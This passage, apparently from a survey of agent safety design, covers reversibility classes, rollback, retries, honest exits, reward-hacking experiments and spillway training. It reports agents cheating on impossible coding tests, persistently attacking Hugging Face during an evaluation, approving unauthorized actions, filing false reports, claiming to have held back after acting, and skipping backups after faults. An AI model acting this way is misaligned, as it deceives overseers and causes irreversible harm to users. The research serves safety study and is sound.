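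Checking an agent's steps together can reveal a problem that no single step shows. Suppose an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a Slack message from the summary. Each step is routine, but together they could publish the key. Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in its test before they broke a rule, while defenses modeled on existing ones stopped 14. Chen and colleagues designed Cordon for this kind of problem and also built the defenses it was compared with, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

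Atomix combines staged commits with compensation. In the travel example, it makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them. It holds the email until the whole workflow has succeeded. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on 500 workflows that went wrong before the email should have gone out.

| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
| --- | --- |
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
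| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email mislabeled | 300 |

Two older methods that hold messages back also sent none, but needed more code for each tool. The last row matters most to a designer because the protection depends on someone correctly labeling the email as irreversible.

Holding actions back has other limits. When the system holds an email, the agent gets a placeholder reply that the email is queued, so it can't continue with a task that depends on the recipient's answer. If the system holds two irreversible actions, it has to release one before the other, and the second may fail after the first has taken effect.

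A simpler option is to delay every deletion or message for a fixed time so that a person can cancel it. This helps only if someone reviews the action before the time runs out.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes for an agent's tool calls, each with a suggested policy.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
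| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without authorization |

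Exact restoration, and therefore R1, has three requirements:

1. The system has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever is acting can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An unclassified tool counts as R4 unless a trusted description supports a lower class. A team can lower a call to R1 by saving a copy first, but only if the system confirms the copy exists before the call runs. Saving a copy does not lower the class of a call that discloses information.

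Applied to the hypothetical database repair from the first section, these definitions give roughly the following classes.

| Call | Class | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the settings file | R0 | Reading changes nothing |
| Drop the corrupt table in the test database | R1 with a saved copy | The agent can reload the copy, and nobody outside uses this database |
| Create the new, empty table | R2 | The agent can drop it again, but some databases keep a small internal record |
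| Drop the production table | R3 or R4 | An administrator may have a separate backup; if not, the data is gone |
| Run the tests | R4 until someone classifies it | The script could do anything |

The two drop commands could be identical apart from the database address, so a gate can't assign a class from the command alone. Even with a perfect backup, dropping the production table would not be R1, because customers might already have seen an empty page or missed a booking. The classes also don't measure severity. Reading the settings file is R0, but the agent got the password that made the disaster possible from that file.

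### What the tests of the classes found

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help catalogue 536 tools from 20 tool servers. Of the 203 tools that change something, they rated 115 as irreversible and only 31 as exactly restorable.

They also built a gate that requires approval for actions at R2 and above. Once the agent has read any data, the gate treats every call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model, and counted the actions that would have needed approval. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The gate would have required approval for that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simple rule that requires approval for every write and no reads.

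All 11 extra catches depend on treating web page requests as a way to leak data. When Waghmare and Sufi counted these requests as ordinary reads, the gate caught 18, the same number as the system it was compared with. The improvement therefore came from watching for leaks, and distinguishing refundable from irreversible actions added no measurable benefit.

The gate didn't reduce the number of approval requests either. Over 1,209 harmless runs, it would have triggered 1,904 requests, nine more than the simple rule. That is about 1.6 per run, so approval fatigue remains a problem.

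The ratings are uncertain. One of the two authors reviewed a sample of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and gave 148 ratings. Of these, 75 matched the catalogue, 67 were higher and six were lower. Agreement was worst for R1, the class for exactly restorable changes, where the reviewer agreed with the catalogue's rating for only one of 31 tools. R1 is also the only class in which an agent may change something without asking first.

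Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this was not an independent review and that the match rate does not measure accuracy. Their replay covers one model and can't show how people would have answered the questions or whether the gate would have prevented harm. For the recovery tests, Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases themselves. The cases were small, and no two people wrote at the same time.

A written reversibility rating is still useful because a team can test it. The catalogue rated Git commits as restorable, but testing showed that the documented undo loses the markers of an unfinished merge. The team would need to add that exception.

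### What a restored agent leaves behind

Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint erases its record of any email it has sent since then, but the recipient still has the email. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that needed information from a coworker named Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier checkpoint would not have restored the account's original name.

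Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

Rollback can also destroy good work. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, an agent edited a file and someone else edited it afterwards. Restoring the whole snapshot erased the later edit in all eight cases. A three-way merge, which compares the snapshot, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit in the four cases where the edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, where both had changed the same line, it left the conflict for a person to resolve.

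This kind of loss is easy to miss. In another test, an agent created a database table and someone added a row to it. Dropping the table destroyed the row but returned the database to its original state, so a program that compared it with the snapshot would have reported a perfect recovery. A recovery test should therefore also check that work done after the agent's action survived.

Partial restoration can mislead the agent too. Cline, a coding agent, lets users restore files and task history separately. If a user restores an old version of the files but the history still records that they passed a security check, the agent may release unchecked files.

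### Repeated payments and safe retries

A restored agent may also repeat an action that already succeeded. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob and then crashes. The framework restores a checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent pays again and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

Banks use unique reference numbers to prevent duplicate payments. If a program sends a request twice with the same number, the bank processes it only once. But an agent that writes its own reference number usually makes up a new one after a restore, so the bank treats the second request as a new payment. When Zheng and colleagues reproduced this in a simulated bank, the payment was duplicated in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one.

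A retry is safe if repeating the request changes nothing further. "Set the rent to 1,200" is safe to repeat as long as nobody has changed the rent in between, but repeating "add 100 to the rent" raises it again. For other actions, the service has to recognize the repeat by its reference number, or someone has to confirm that the first attempt failed. The scaffold should create this number itself, store it outside the checkpoint before the first attempt and reuse it for every retry.

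Reusing the same reference number is not enough if the restored agent changes the payee. Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a program that would record every irreversible call and have a small model compare new calls with that record after a restore. If only details such as the reference number had changed, ACRFence would return the original reply without sending the request again. If the amount or the payee had changed, it would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. They have not built ACRFence, and the comparing model could make mistakes.

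A scaffold can record a payment before or after making it, but neither order solves the problem. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows involving payments, messages and other outside changes, with a failure between the two steps. Acting first led to a bad recovery in 90 cases, typically a repeated action. Recording first led to one in 93 cases, typically because the restored agent skipped an action that had never happened.

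These tests forced a failure at the worst moment, so they don't show how often such failures occur. In only 2.3% of 1,735 ordinary benchmark runs, the same researchers found outside effects that the restored agent no longer had a record of. Most of those tasks never used an outside service, so an agent that handles payments would probably have a higher rate.

Restoring an earlier checkpoint can also give an agent back a single-use approval it has already used, and the agent then has no record of using it. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it a second time, while a service that kept a list of used approvals refused it.

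Developers can't assume that a framework will keep an agent from repeating actions when it resumes. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested whether five frameworks carry out each action at most once despite interruptions and crashes, and no two behaved the same way. LangGraph repeated finished work after a crash, but not after a pause for approval. CrewAI repeated completed steps even though its documentation says it doesn't. When several processes resumed from one approval at the same time, usually all of them carried out the approved action. Khan fixed this with a shared record that lets only one process claim the approval.

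### Do agents do better with a rollback tool?

Agents complete more tasks with a well-designed rollback tool, at least in environments the tool can restore. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool for requesting a rollback. The agent only states why it is stuck. A reviewer, the same model with different instructions, decides whether to roll back. It also checks the run from time to time without being asked. For a rollback, the system picks the latest checkpoint that avoids the problem and gives the restored agent notes on what went wrong.

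Yu and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require web research. The table shows average success rates.

| Model | No rollback | GA-Rollback, an older method | Yu and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 41.0% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 47.7% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 70.0% | 76.5% |

With two of the three models, the older method did worse than not rolling back at all. It rolled back about three times per science task, while the new method did so about once, so frequent rollback may throw away useful progress.

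The notes matter as much as the rollback. On the science tasks, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 67.9% of the time with neither, 69.4% with rollback alone, 70.5% with notes alone and 76.8% with both.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, found a larger effect with a tool that lets the agent itself choose which checkpoint to restore. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 62.2% to 87.8% on 82 engineering tasks. In one task, an agent without rollback had to preserve six deliberately broken test files but overwrote them by running a program with the wrong setting. It recreated broken files that didn't match the originals, and failed. A second agent made the same mistake but used rollback to restore the originals, kept its earlier repairs and finished the task.

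Two incomplete versions of the tool did worse than using no tool. The success rate fell to 51.2% when the restored agent got no notes. It fell to 43.9% when the tool restored the agent's memory but not its files, because the files no longer matched what the agent remembered. A third version, which restored the agent's files but not its memory, reached 65.9%, slightly better than no tool.

The full tool's gain of nearly 26 points is probably unusually large, because Zhuang and colleagues built the 82 tasks themselves and many involve operations that ordinary tools can't reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, the gain was only 4.4 points. AgentRewind doesn't restore anything outside the workspace folder, so it would not have brought back the production table in the database repair.

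### Does easy undo invite carelessness?

If an agent or its user knows that mistakes are reversible, they may take less care. Suppose rollback removes a share *u* of the harm from mistakes, but carelessness multiplies the number of mistakes by *g*. Ignoring the cost of the rollbacks themselves, total harm falls only if

*g*(1 − *u*) < 1

If rollback removes 90% of the harm, mistakes would have to become ten times as common to cancel the benefit. If it removes only half, because the rest comes from emails and payments, mistakes would only have to double. Carelessness is therefore most dangerous when it spreads from actions that rollback covers to actions it doesn't.

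There is little direct evidence on whether agents attempt more destructive actions because they can reverse them, and neither rollback study measured this. The agents in Yu and colleagues' science tests rolled back fewer than 1.3 times per task on average, which doesn't suggest heavy reliance on the tool, but a reviewer had to approve each rollback.

A related result suggests that agents don't adjust their caution much to the safeguards around them. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) changed one condition at a time in recorded agent runs and asked 20 models for the next action. When the change removed a review that would have preceded an action, 52.3% of previously safe cases became unsafe. Agents that reacted strongly to safeguards should have become more careful once the review was gone. If agents are just as insensitive to whether an action can be undone, they might not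 become careless when undo is available, but they also wouldn't take extra care with irreversible actions.

A designer can reduce the risk by having the scaffold take snapshots without telling the agent, though the agent then can't ask for a rollback. The scaffold can also record every rollback as a failure and report it to the team. Otherwise the team might not notice that its agent deletes the wrong table every week, because someone always restores it.

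## Can an agent be given a better option than pressing on?

Designers can give an agent an honest exit, which is a tool or instruction that lets it stop, report that a task is impossible, or ask a person. In the database repair, for example, the agent could report that its password has expired instead of searching for another one. Most of the models researchers have tested cheat less when given such an exit. But some rarely use it, and others notice the problem only after they have acted.

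OpenAI lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes of the Hugging Face break-in. Its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and some tried riskier strategies as they spent more effort on reasoning. Most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. But some had read the evaluation's public code, and the belief spread that the grader would also check how an agent had found its answer. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days, but this didn't improve their scores because OpenAI's version made no such check. If they had been able to ask a person how the grading worked, the answer might have ended the attack.

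### The case for informed abstention

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that agents press on because developers reward them for it, a tendency they call compliance bias. In training, human raters tend to prefer confident answers. Benchmarks count completed tasks, and companies track completion rates. The paper cites a finding that graders for web agents gave zero both to an agent that declined to act and to one that leaked a user's credit card number.

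Under such scoring, an unsure agent loses nothing by guessing. Suppose a correct guess scores 1, stopping scores 0 and a wrong guess costs *L*. An agent that is right with probability *q* does better by guessing only if

*q* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

If *L* is 0, any guess is worth making. If a wrong guess loses nine times what a right one gains, the agent should stop unless it is more than 90% sure.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose *informed abstention*, a pause that blocks the next tool call, identifies what is missing and leads to a definite next step. It covers three kinds of gap, shown here with examples from the database repair.

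| Gap | Example | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification: a required detail is missing | There are two test databases, and the user didn't say which one is corrupt | Ask for that detail |
| Verification: the agent can't confirm something it relies on | The address might belong to production | Make one limited check, then hand over to a person if the answer is still unclear |
| Authority: nobody has approved this step | The only working credential was issued for something else | State what the action would change and ask for approval |

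They tested the idea on 144 simulated scenarios in staff management and server maintenance. In 120 hazardous scenarios the agent should pause, and in the other 24 the user has clearly approved the action. One group of agents was told to work without delay. A second was told to avoid guessing and to confirm sensitive operations. A third had the second group's instructions plus a capability gate, which the paper calls a checkpoint. In each cell below, the first number is the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent paused or the checkpoint blocked the action, and the second is the share of approved actions that went through smoothly.

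| Model | No policy | Instructions only | Instructions and checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

With instructions alone, GPT-4o carried out only one of the 24 approved actions. The checkpoint seems to solve this, but the third group's instructions also told the agent not to ask again once the user had approved, which alone could explain much of the improvement in the second number. The first number may understate the checkpoint's benefit, because the researchers say that in the remaining 9% to 12.5% of hazardous scenarios, the agents declined without calling a tool.

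### Do agents notice when to stop?

An exit that depends on the agent's judgment works only if the agent recognizes that it should stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. In one version the agent should act, and in the other something makes the action wrong, such as contradictory instructions or a failed tool. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random gets at most 25% of the pairs right.

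The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should do but only 59.1% of those they should decline. They were no more likely to stop correctly when the task would change something than when it only asked for information. All the models date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

The agent often had the information it needed. Where the warning sign appeared only during the task, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned it. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. By then, an honest report was too late, and a rollback tool would not help if the airline had already sold the seat.

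Sometimes the agent's report was wrong or missing. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have declined, it took the action and then claimed to have held back. In another 17.8%, it held back but didn't clearly tell the user. This second failure does little harm, but the user can't observe it and might assume the agent finished the job.

### Coding tasks that nobody can complete honestly

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured what agents do when a task has no honest solution. They changed the tests in existing coding problems to contradict the written specification, for example by expecting the answer 3 where the specification requires 2. A second version keeps the original test and adds a contradictory one. In either version, an agent can pass all the tests only by violating the specification. Doing so is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high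 score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded.

The agents had instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of the larger software tasks with contradictory tests. In one case it created an object that counted as equal to any text, so that two incompatible tests would both pass.

The researchers then added an exit. If an agent submitted the phrase `flag_for_human_intervention`, the run ended immediately. The cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. The exit slightly reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks.

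One likely reason the exit made such a difference is that it gave agents a way to finish. The instructions had already told them to stop, but without the exit, the run continued after an agent stopped and explained. The agent received a message that its submission had failed and had to use its remaining turns.

The wording of instructions can also matter a great deal, but its effect varies between tasks. Stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on shorter programming problems, but only from 66% to 54% on the larger software tasks.

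### Reporting tools and newer models

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5. The nine programming problems could be solved honestly, but their faulty automatic checkers could reject correct code. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote expected answers directly into its code or edited the test files.

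Some agents got a tool for reporting a defect to an independent authority, some got a written policy against cheating, and others got both. Each row of the table covers 360 runs.

| What the agent had | Runs with cheating | Runs in which it used the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 23.6% | Not available |
| A short instruction not to cheat | 16.9% | Not available |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 16.4% |
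| Written policy | 9.7% | Not available |
| Tool and policy | 5.3% | 26.4% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models never cheated, and the two that still did were Gemini models. The share of problems that agents solved barely changed, so they don't seem to have used the tool to avoid difficult work.

The tool and the policy seem to work largely independently, although Gomez emphasizes their combination. The tool alone cut the odds of cheating by a factor of about 2.1, and the policy alone by a factor of 4.1. If their effects multiplied, the two together would cut the odds by a factor of 8.8, close to the 9.2 that Gomez measured. It is uncertain how much of the tool's effect came from the tool itself, because its instructions already included a short policy, that reporting was "always preferable to gaming the tests".

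The agents often noticed a defect without reporting it. A monitor found concerns about the checker in their reasoning and code comments in 44% of all runs, but the agents mentioned such concerns in their submitted answers in only 12%. Of the 154 reports they made with the reporting tool, 153 identified the real defect. In 73 of the runs where the tool was available, these reports revealed defects that the monitor had missed. A team could use the reports to fix its tests, which a refusal alone wouldn't help it do.

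Nine problems from one benchmark are a narrow basis for general claims. Gomez also left out six models that cheated in less than 8% of screening runs, so the results come from models already prone to cheating.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that other agents' behavior can make an exit almost useless. Vaid gave agents impossible coding problems and let them report the problem instead of passing the test. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone and 94% of the time when it could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see such a cheat. In another study that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so which company's models do better may depend on the setup.

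Even after seeing a cheat that a reviewer had almost always rejected, 59 of 172 agents still cheated. Where an honest agent put its report also mattered. A note in the shared record explaining why the agent had stopped made almost no difference (78 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 81 without the note). In another experiment, a warning in the team's chat that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 61 of 80 agents to 12, and a second warning cut it to two. A scaffold that runs several agents should therefore send a defect report to all of them, and do so early, because most agents ignored a warning once the system had accepted a cheat.

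An exit is also unlikely to help when the agent could do the work honestly but a shortcut is easier. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants such shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and judges classified 57% of solutions as reward hacking. A prompt about producing valid results lowered the rate by only 6 percentage points.

### When a person has to answer

A request for help is useful only if the person who receives it can make a better decision than the agent. Suppose an action is harmful with probability *p* and would then cost *C*. Asking about it costs *k*, and the reviewer stops a harmful action with probability *h*. Asking is worthwhile if

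*phC* > *k*

If the harm would cost $50,000 and each question costs $20, as in the first section, an agent with a perfect reviewer should ask whenever the chance of harm is above 0.04%. Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, which would raise the threshold to about 0.3%. Late in a session they caught about 5%, which would raise it to 0.8%, so an agent that asks too many questions makes each one less valuable.

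Requests for help also tend to arrive together, because one fault can affect many tasks. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tasks a day, agents ask for help on 2% of them, and each answer takes ten minutes. One person can handle that in under three and a half hours. Then someone breaks a test suite that many projects share, and agents ask for help on a quarter of the tasks, close to the 26.4% in Gomez's experiment. Answering them would take about 42 hours a day. Waymo's remote assistants fell behind in the same way during the San Francisco power cut. But nearly all the questions about the broken test suite would have the same answer, so the scaffold could group reports by cause and let a person answer each group once.

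The scaffold also needs a rule for when nobody replies. Silence should count as a refusal, at least for a consequential action, and only an identified person should be able to approve such an action. During the Hugging Face incident, an agent recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized, and it rightly paused. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the action, then posted "GO" on their message board and set a six-minute deadline.

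Reports can also be false. Gomez cites experiments by Ye and Steinhardt in which misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate competitors, so the person reading a report needs evidence from outside the agent, such as the scaffold's log. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that a handover explain what the agent attempted, which condition it could not meet and what the person has to decide.

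Even a good handover can shift blame unfairly. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the person nearest a machine takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes.

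Someone who approves an agent's actions is in a similar position. In Yan's experiment, participants had personally approved most of the overreaching actions that went ahead. A company's approval log would make each approval look like the reviewer's decision, even if the request hid the danger or was the three-hundredth that day. A fairer log would also record what the reviewer saw, how long they had and how many requests were waiting. Investigators could then ask whether the reviewer had a realistic chance of stopping the action, and who had decided how many reviewers to employ.

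### Spillway motivations

The exits described so far give an agent something else to do. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, instead proposes changing why a model would cheat. The problem begins in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Flawed scoring can reward cheating, and the model might then learn something more dangerous than the cheat itself, such as a general tendency to deceive people or seek power.

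Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests steering this pressure towards a mild wish to score well on the current task. The method, named after dam spillways, has three steps:

1. **Teach the wish before reinforcement learning.** Developers train the model on material that describes a harmless interest in its score, much like a student's interest in good grades. The model should care only about the current task and believe what developers tell it about the scoring.
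2. **Let training strengthen this wish.** When the model can't solve a task honestly, it may cheat to get the score. The hope is that the reward then reinforces the wish to score well instead of a worse motive.
3. **Satisfy the wish in deployment.** Developers tell the model that it will get full marks whatever it does. Cheating then gains it nothing, so its other motives, such as wanting to help the user, should decide what it does.

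Suppose a model can't get a program to pass its tests, but can make them appear to pass with a command that ends the program early. The model uses the command in training, but in deployment it already has the maximum score, so it tries to fix the program and tells the user if it can't.

The third step builds on Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, which focuses on a model that mostly wants to help and can't yet overpower its developers, but does careless safety research because of its drive to score well.

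Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning strengthens a preference for high scores. OpenAI tested several versions of o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. Later versions were more inclined to follow a grader's preferences over those of users or developers. This supports the concern behind the proposal but doesn't establish that developers can steer the preference into a harmless form.

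A related method, inoculation prompting, tells a model during training that cheating is allowed or wanted, so that it doesn't learn to cheat when nobody has asked it to. Redwood Research sees the spillway as an additional safeguard, because a model may learn during training to ignore such a prompt. Redwood notes that Claude Opus 4.6 still cheats on impossible tasks, although Anthropic probably used inoculation prompting to train it.

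The largest uncertainty is whether the model's good motives survive training. If the wish to score well replaces them, satisfying it leaves nothing reliable to guide the model. The method also fails if cheating becomes a reflex that no longer depends on the score. Redwood Research lists six further drawbacks:

1. The model may cheat earlier and more often in training, because the idea of scoring well is always present. It might then learn fewer useful skills and more reflexive cheats.
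2. If developers present score-seeking as acceptable, the model's good motives may resist cheating less, even in deployment.
3. The spillway may weaken inoculation prompting, since training could reinforce the wish to score well when it would otherwise have reinforced following instructions.
4. The model may connect its skills with the pursuit of a score. Once satisfied, it might stop trying hard, and offering it extra marks could bring back the cheating.
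5. A model with one unified goal may be better at scheming than one with a collection of separate bad habits.
6. Explaining the method to the model draws its attention to the fact that it is in training, which might make it more likely to resist later attempts to change it.

### The first test of a spillway

*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* reports an experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024. The researchers used programming problems in which one test expected an answer that was off by one. Correct code therefore earned no reward. The model could see all the tests, so it could cheat by writing the expected answers into its code.

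The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about an AI called PRISM-4, which mildly wants a score of 1. They then gave the model a warm start, a short round of training on 200 example problems in which PRISM-4 has not been promised full marks, thinks about its wish for a high score and decides to cheat. Next, they ran reinforcement learning on 93 problems with the same message that full marks were not guaranteed. Finally, they promised the model full marks and tested it on ten new problems.

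| Training method | Cheating in the final test |
| --- | --- |
| Spillway with warm start | About 10% |
| Spillway without warm start | About 100% |
| Best general inoculation prompt | About 50% |
| Inoculation prompt that names the exact cheat | About 0% |

Without the warm start, the spillway failed completely. This is a serious limitation because the warm start used the same cheat that the model would later find during reinforcement learning. Developers who know a cheat in advance could often detect and penalize it directly, so a useful spillway has to work for cheats that nobody has predicted.

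The comparison with inoculation prompting is also unequal, as the researchers acknowledge, because the spillway models had two rounds of preparation before reinforcement learning and the others had none. After the warm start, the model already cheated about 40% of the time without the promise of full marks and almost never with it. Reinforcement learning therefore had less to change, which may explain part of the good result. Every training problem was faulty, so the model gained no useful skill, and the researchers note that leaving it untrained would have been better.

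The model hadn't quite learned the intended motive either. Without the promise of full marks, it cheated even on simple problems with correct tests, where an honest answer would have earned the same score. This fits an objection from commenters that the model may only have learned to cheat after one prompt and behave after the other, without acquiring a motivation that the promise satisfies. They suggested repeating the experiment with two unrelated labels in place of the messages about full marks, or with training and test prompts that differ by only a few words. If the labels separated the two behaviors equally well, the 10% result would not be evidence for a spillway motivation.

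## Do failure paths hold when an agent looks for another way?

A failure path holds against a persistent agent only if it covers every route to the harmful effect. A melted fuse is enough to stop an electric current, but an agent that is refused still has a task to finish and may look for another tool, file or credential that works.

A partial safeguard protects less against an agent that looks for another way. Suppose an agent could drop a database table through any of five tools, and a gate covers four of them. The gate prevents the drop 80% of the time if the agent picks one tool at random and stops when refused, but never if the agent keeps trying until a tool works. The share of failures that a path catches, *r*, therefore depends partly on how persistent the agent is. A team that measures *r* on an agent that gives up easily will overestimate it for a more persistent one.

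Persistence is also a selling point of newer models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that persistence lets models solve difficult, open-ended problems but gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access to one such model after seeing failures during limited internal use that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

### Stock-market circuit breakers

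Financial markets are a precedent, because traders change their behavior when they expect a safeguard to act. One such safeguard, the stock-market circuit breaker, halts trading once prices have fallen by a set amount, to give investors time to gather information.

China introduced a stock market circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. Prices hit both limits on January 4, the first day of trading, and the index reached the second limit only seven minutes after the market reopened (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*). On January 7 it took one minute. Notices from HKEX, the Hong Kong exchange, put the first halt that day at 9:42 a.m., the reopening at 9:57 and the 7% fall at 9:58. Investors could trade for only about 13 minutes that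 day. The regulator suspended the breaker that night, and SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* reports that Shanghai's main index closed 1.97% higher the next day.

The breaker probably didn't start the fall. According to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), the regulator said it was "not the main reason for the market slump", but admitted it had done more harm than good. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from the Bank of Finland's research institute, attributes the fall partly to the end of a six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders. It adds that the breaker would have halted trading 20 times the previous summer, so the limits were tight for such a volatile market.

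Chen and colleagues built a mathematical model of why a circuit breaker can speed up a fall in prices. Two groups of investors disagree about how fast dividends will grow, and the optimists borrow money to buy shares. They can't sell during a halt, whatever news arrives, so they can't safely keep their loans through one. When trading halts, the price therefore has to fall to what the pessimists think the shares are worth, even if the pessimists own little of the market's wealth. Optimists who see a halt coming sell beforehand, which pushes the price towards the limit that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. In the model, it is negligible while the price is far from the limit and generally grows as the price gets closer, until a halt is nearly certain with or without it.

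The evidence from real markets is mixed. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* summarizes a test of the model on US futures trading from 2013 to 2020. Volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached a halt, as the model predicts. But a market near its limit has already fallen far, and might be volatile for that reason alone. WFE, the trade body for stock exchanges, studied the four US halts of March 2020 and found that traders tended to hold back just before them, which doesn't fit a magnet effect. Exchanges have an interest in defending their safeguards, but the finding could still be right.

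The comparison with agents is also imperfect because the traders sold in expectation of a halt, while a refused agent usually changes course only after the refusal. A closer parallel would be an agent that sees its time limit approaching and skips a backup to finish, but this is a conjecture.

Chen and colleagues' warning about data applies more directly. They point out that prices from before a breaker existed will underestimate how often it trips, so designers who rely on them may set the limit too tight. Logs from before a gate existed similarly contain no examples of what agents do after the gate refuses them.

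### Agents that carry on without a safeguard

*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a safeguard fails. Each task had a required protective step, such as backing up a file before changing it, scanning a document before uploading it or validating access before querying a database. Seven models worked on 12 tasks under three conditions, for a total of 756 runs. In one condition everything worked. In another, the researchers injected faults at random, and in the third they injected faults into the protective step.

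| Condition | Runs that lacked the required protection | Runs that lost it after a fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No faults | 33.5% (84 of 251) | Not applicable |
| Random faults | 37.2% | 3.6% (9 of 247) |
| Faults in the protective step | 49.4% | 16.5% (41 of 249) |

Agents still completed the task in 39 of the 50 runs that lost protection after a fault. A team that tracked only completed tasks would have counted those 39 runs as successes.

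The first row is at least as worrying, because a third of the runs lacked protection even though nothing had gone wrong. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a safeguard after a targeted fault, but it had ignored the safeguard from the start in 25 of its 36 runs. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs. The gap between random and targeted faults calls for some caution, because the two kinds of fault didn't reach the agents equally often.

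Several of the models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. But targeted faults also raised the share of unprotected runs by 22 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 2026 model.

Clearer information didn't reliably help. In a further 1,296 runs with four models, agents dropped the protection about equally often whether the failed step reported a failure (43 of 143 runs), an incomplete result (44 of 143) or an unknown result (48 of 142). In 68 runs, agents kept planning unprotected actions after a verification tool had confirmed that the protection was missing. Every loss of protection followed a new model response, so none came from tool calls the agent had queued before the failure.

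Some agents dropped the protection more often when the step could fail more times. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped it in 7 of 36 runs when the researchers set the step to fail once, in 16 when it could fail twice and in 20 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend.

In the hypothetical database repair, this failure would occur if the backup command returned an error and the agent dropped the table anyway. The repair might even succeed, and nobody would find out that the backup was missing until they needed it.

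### Attaching the duty to the effect

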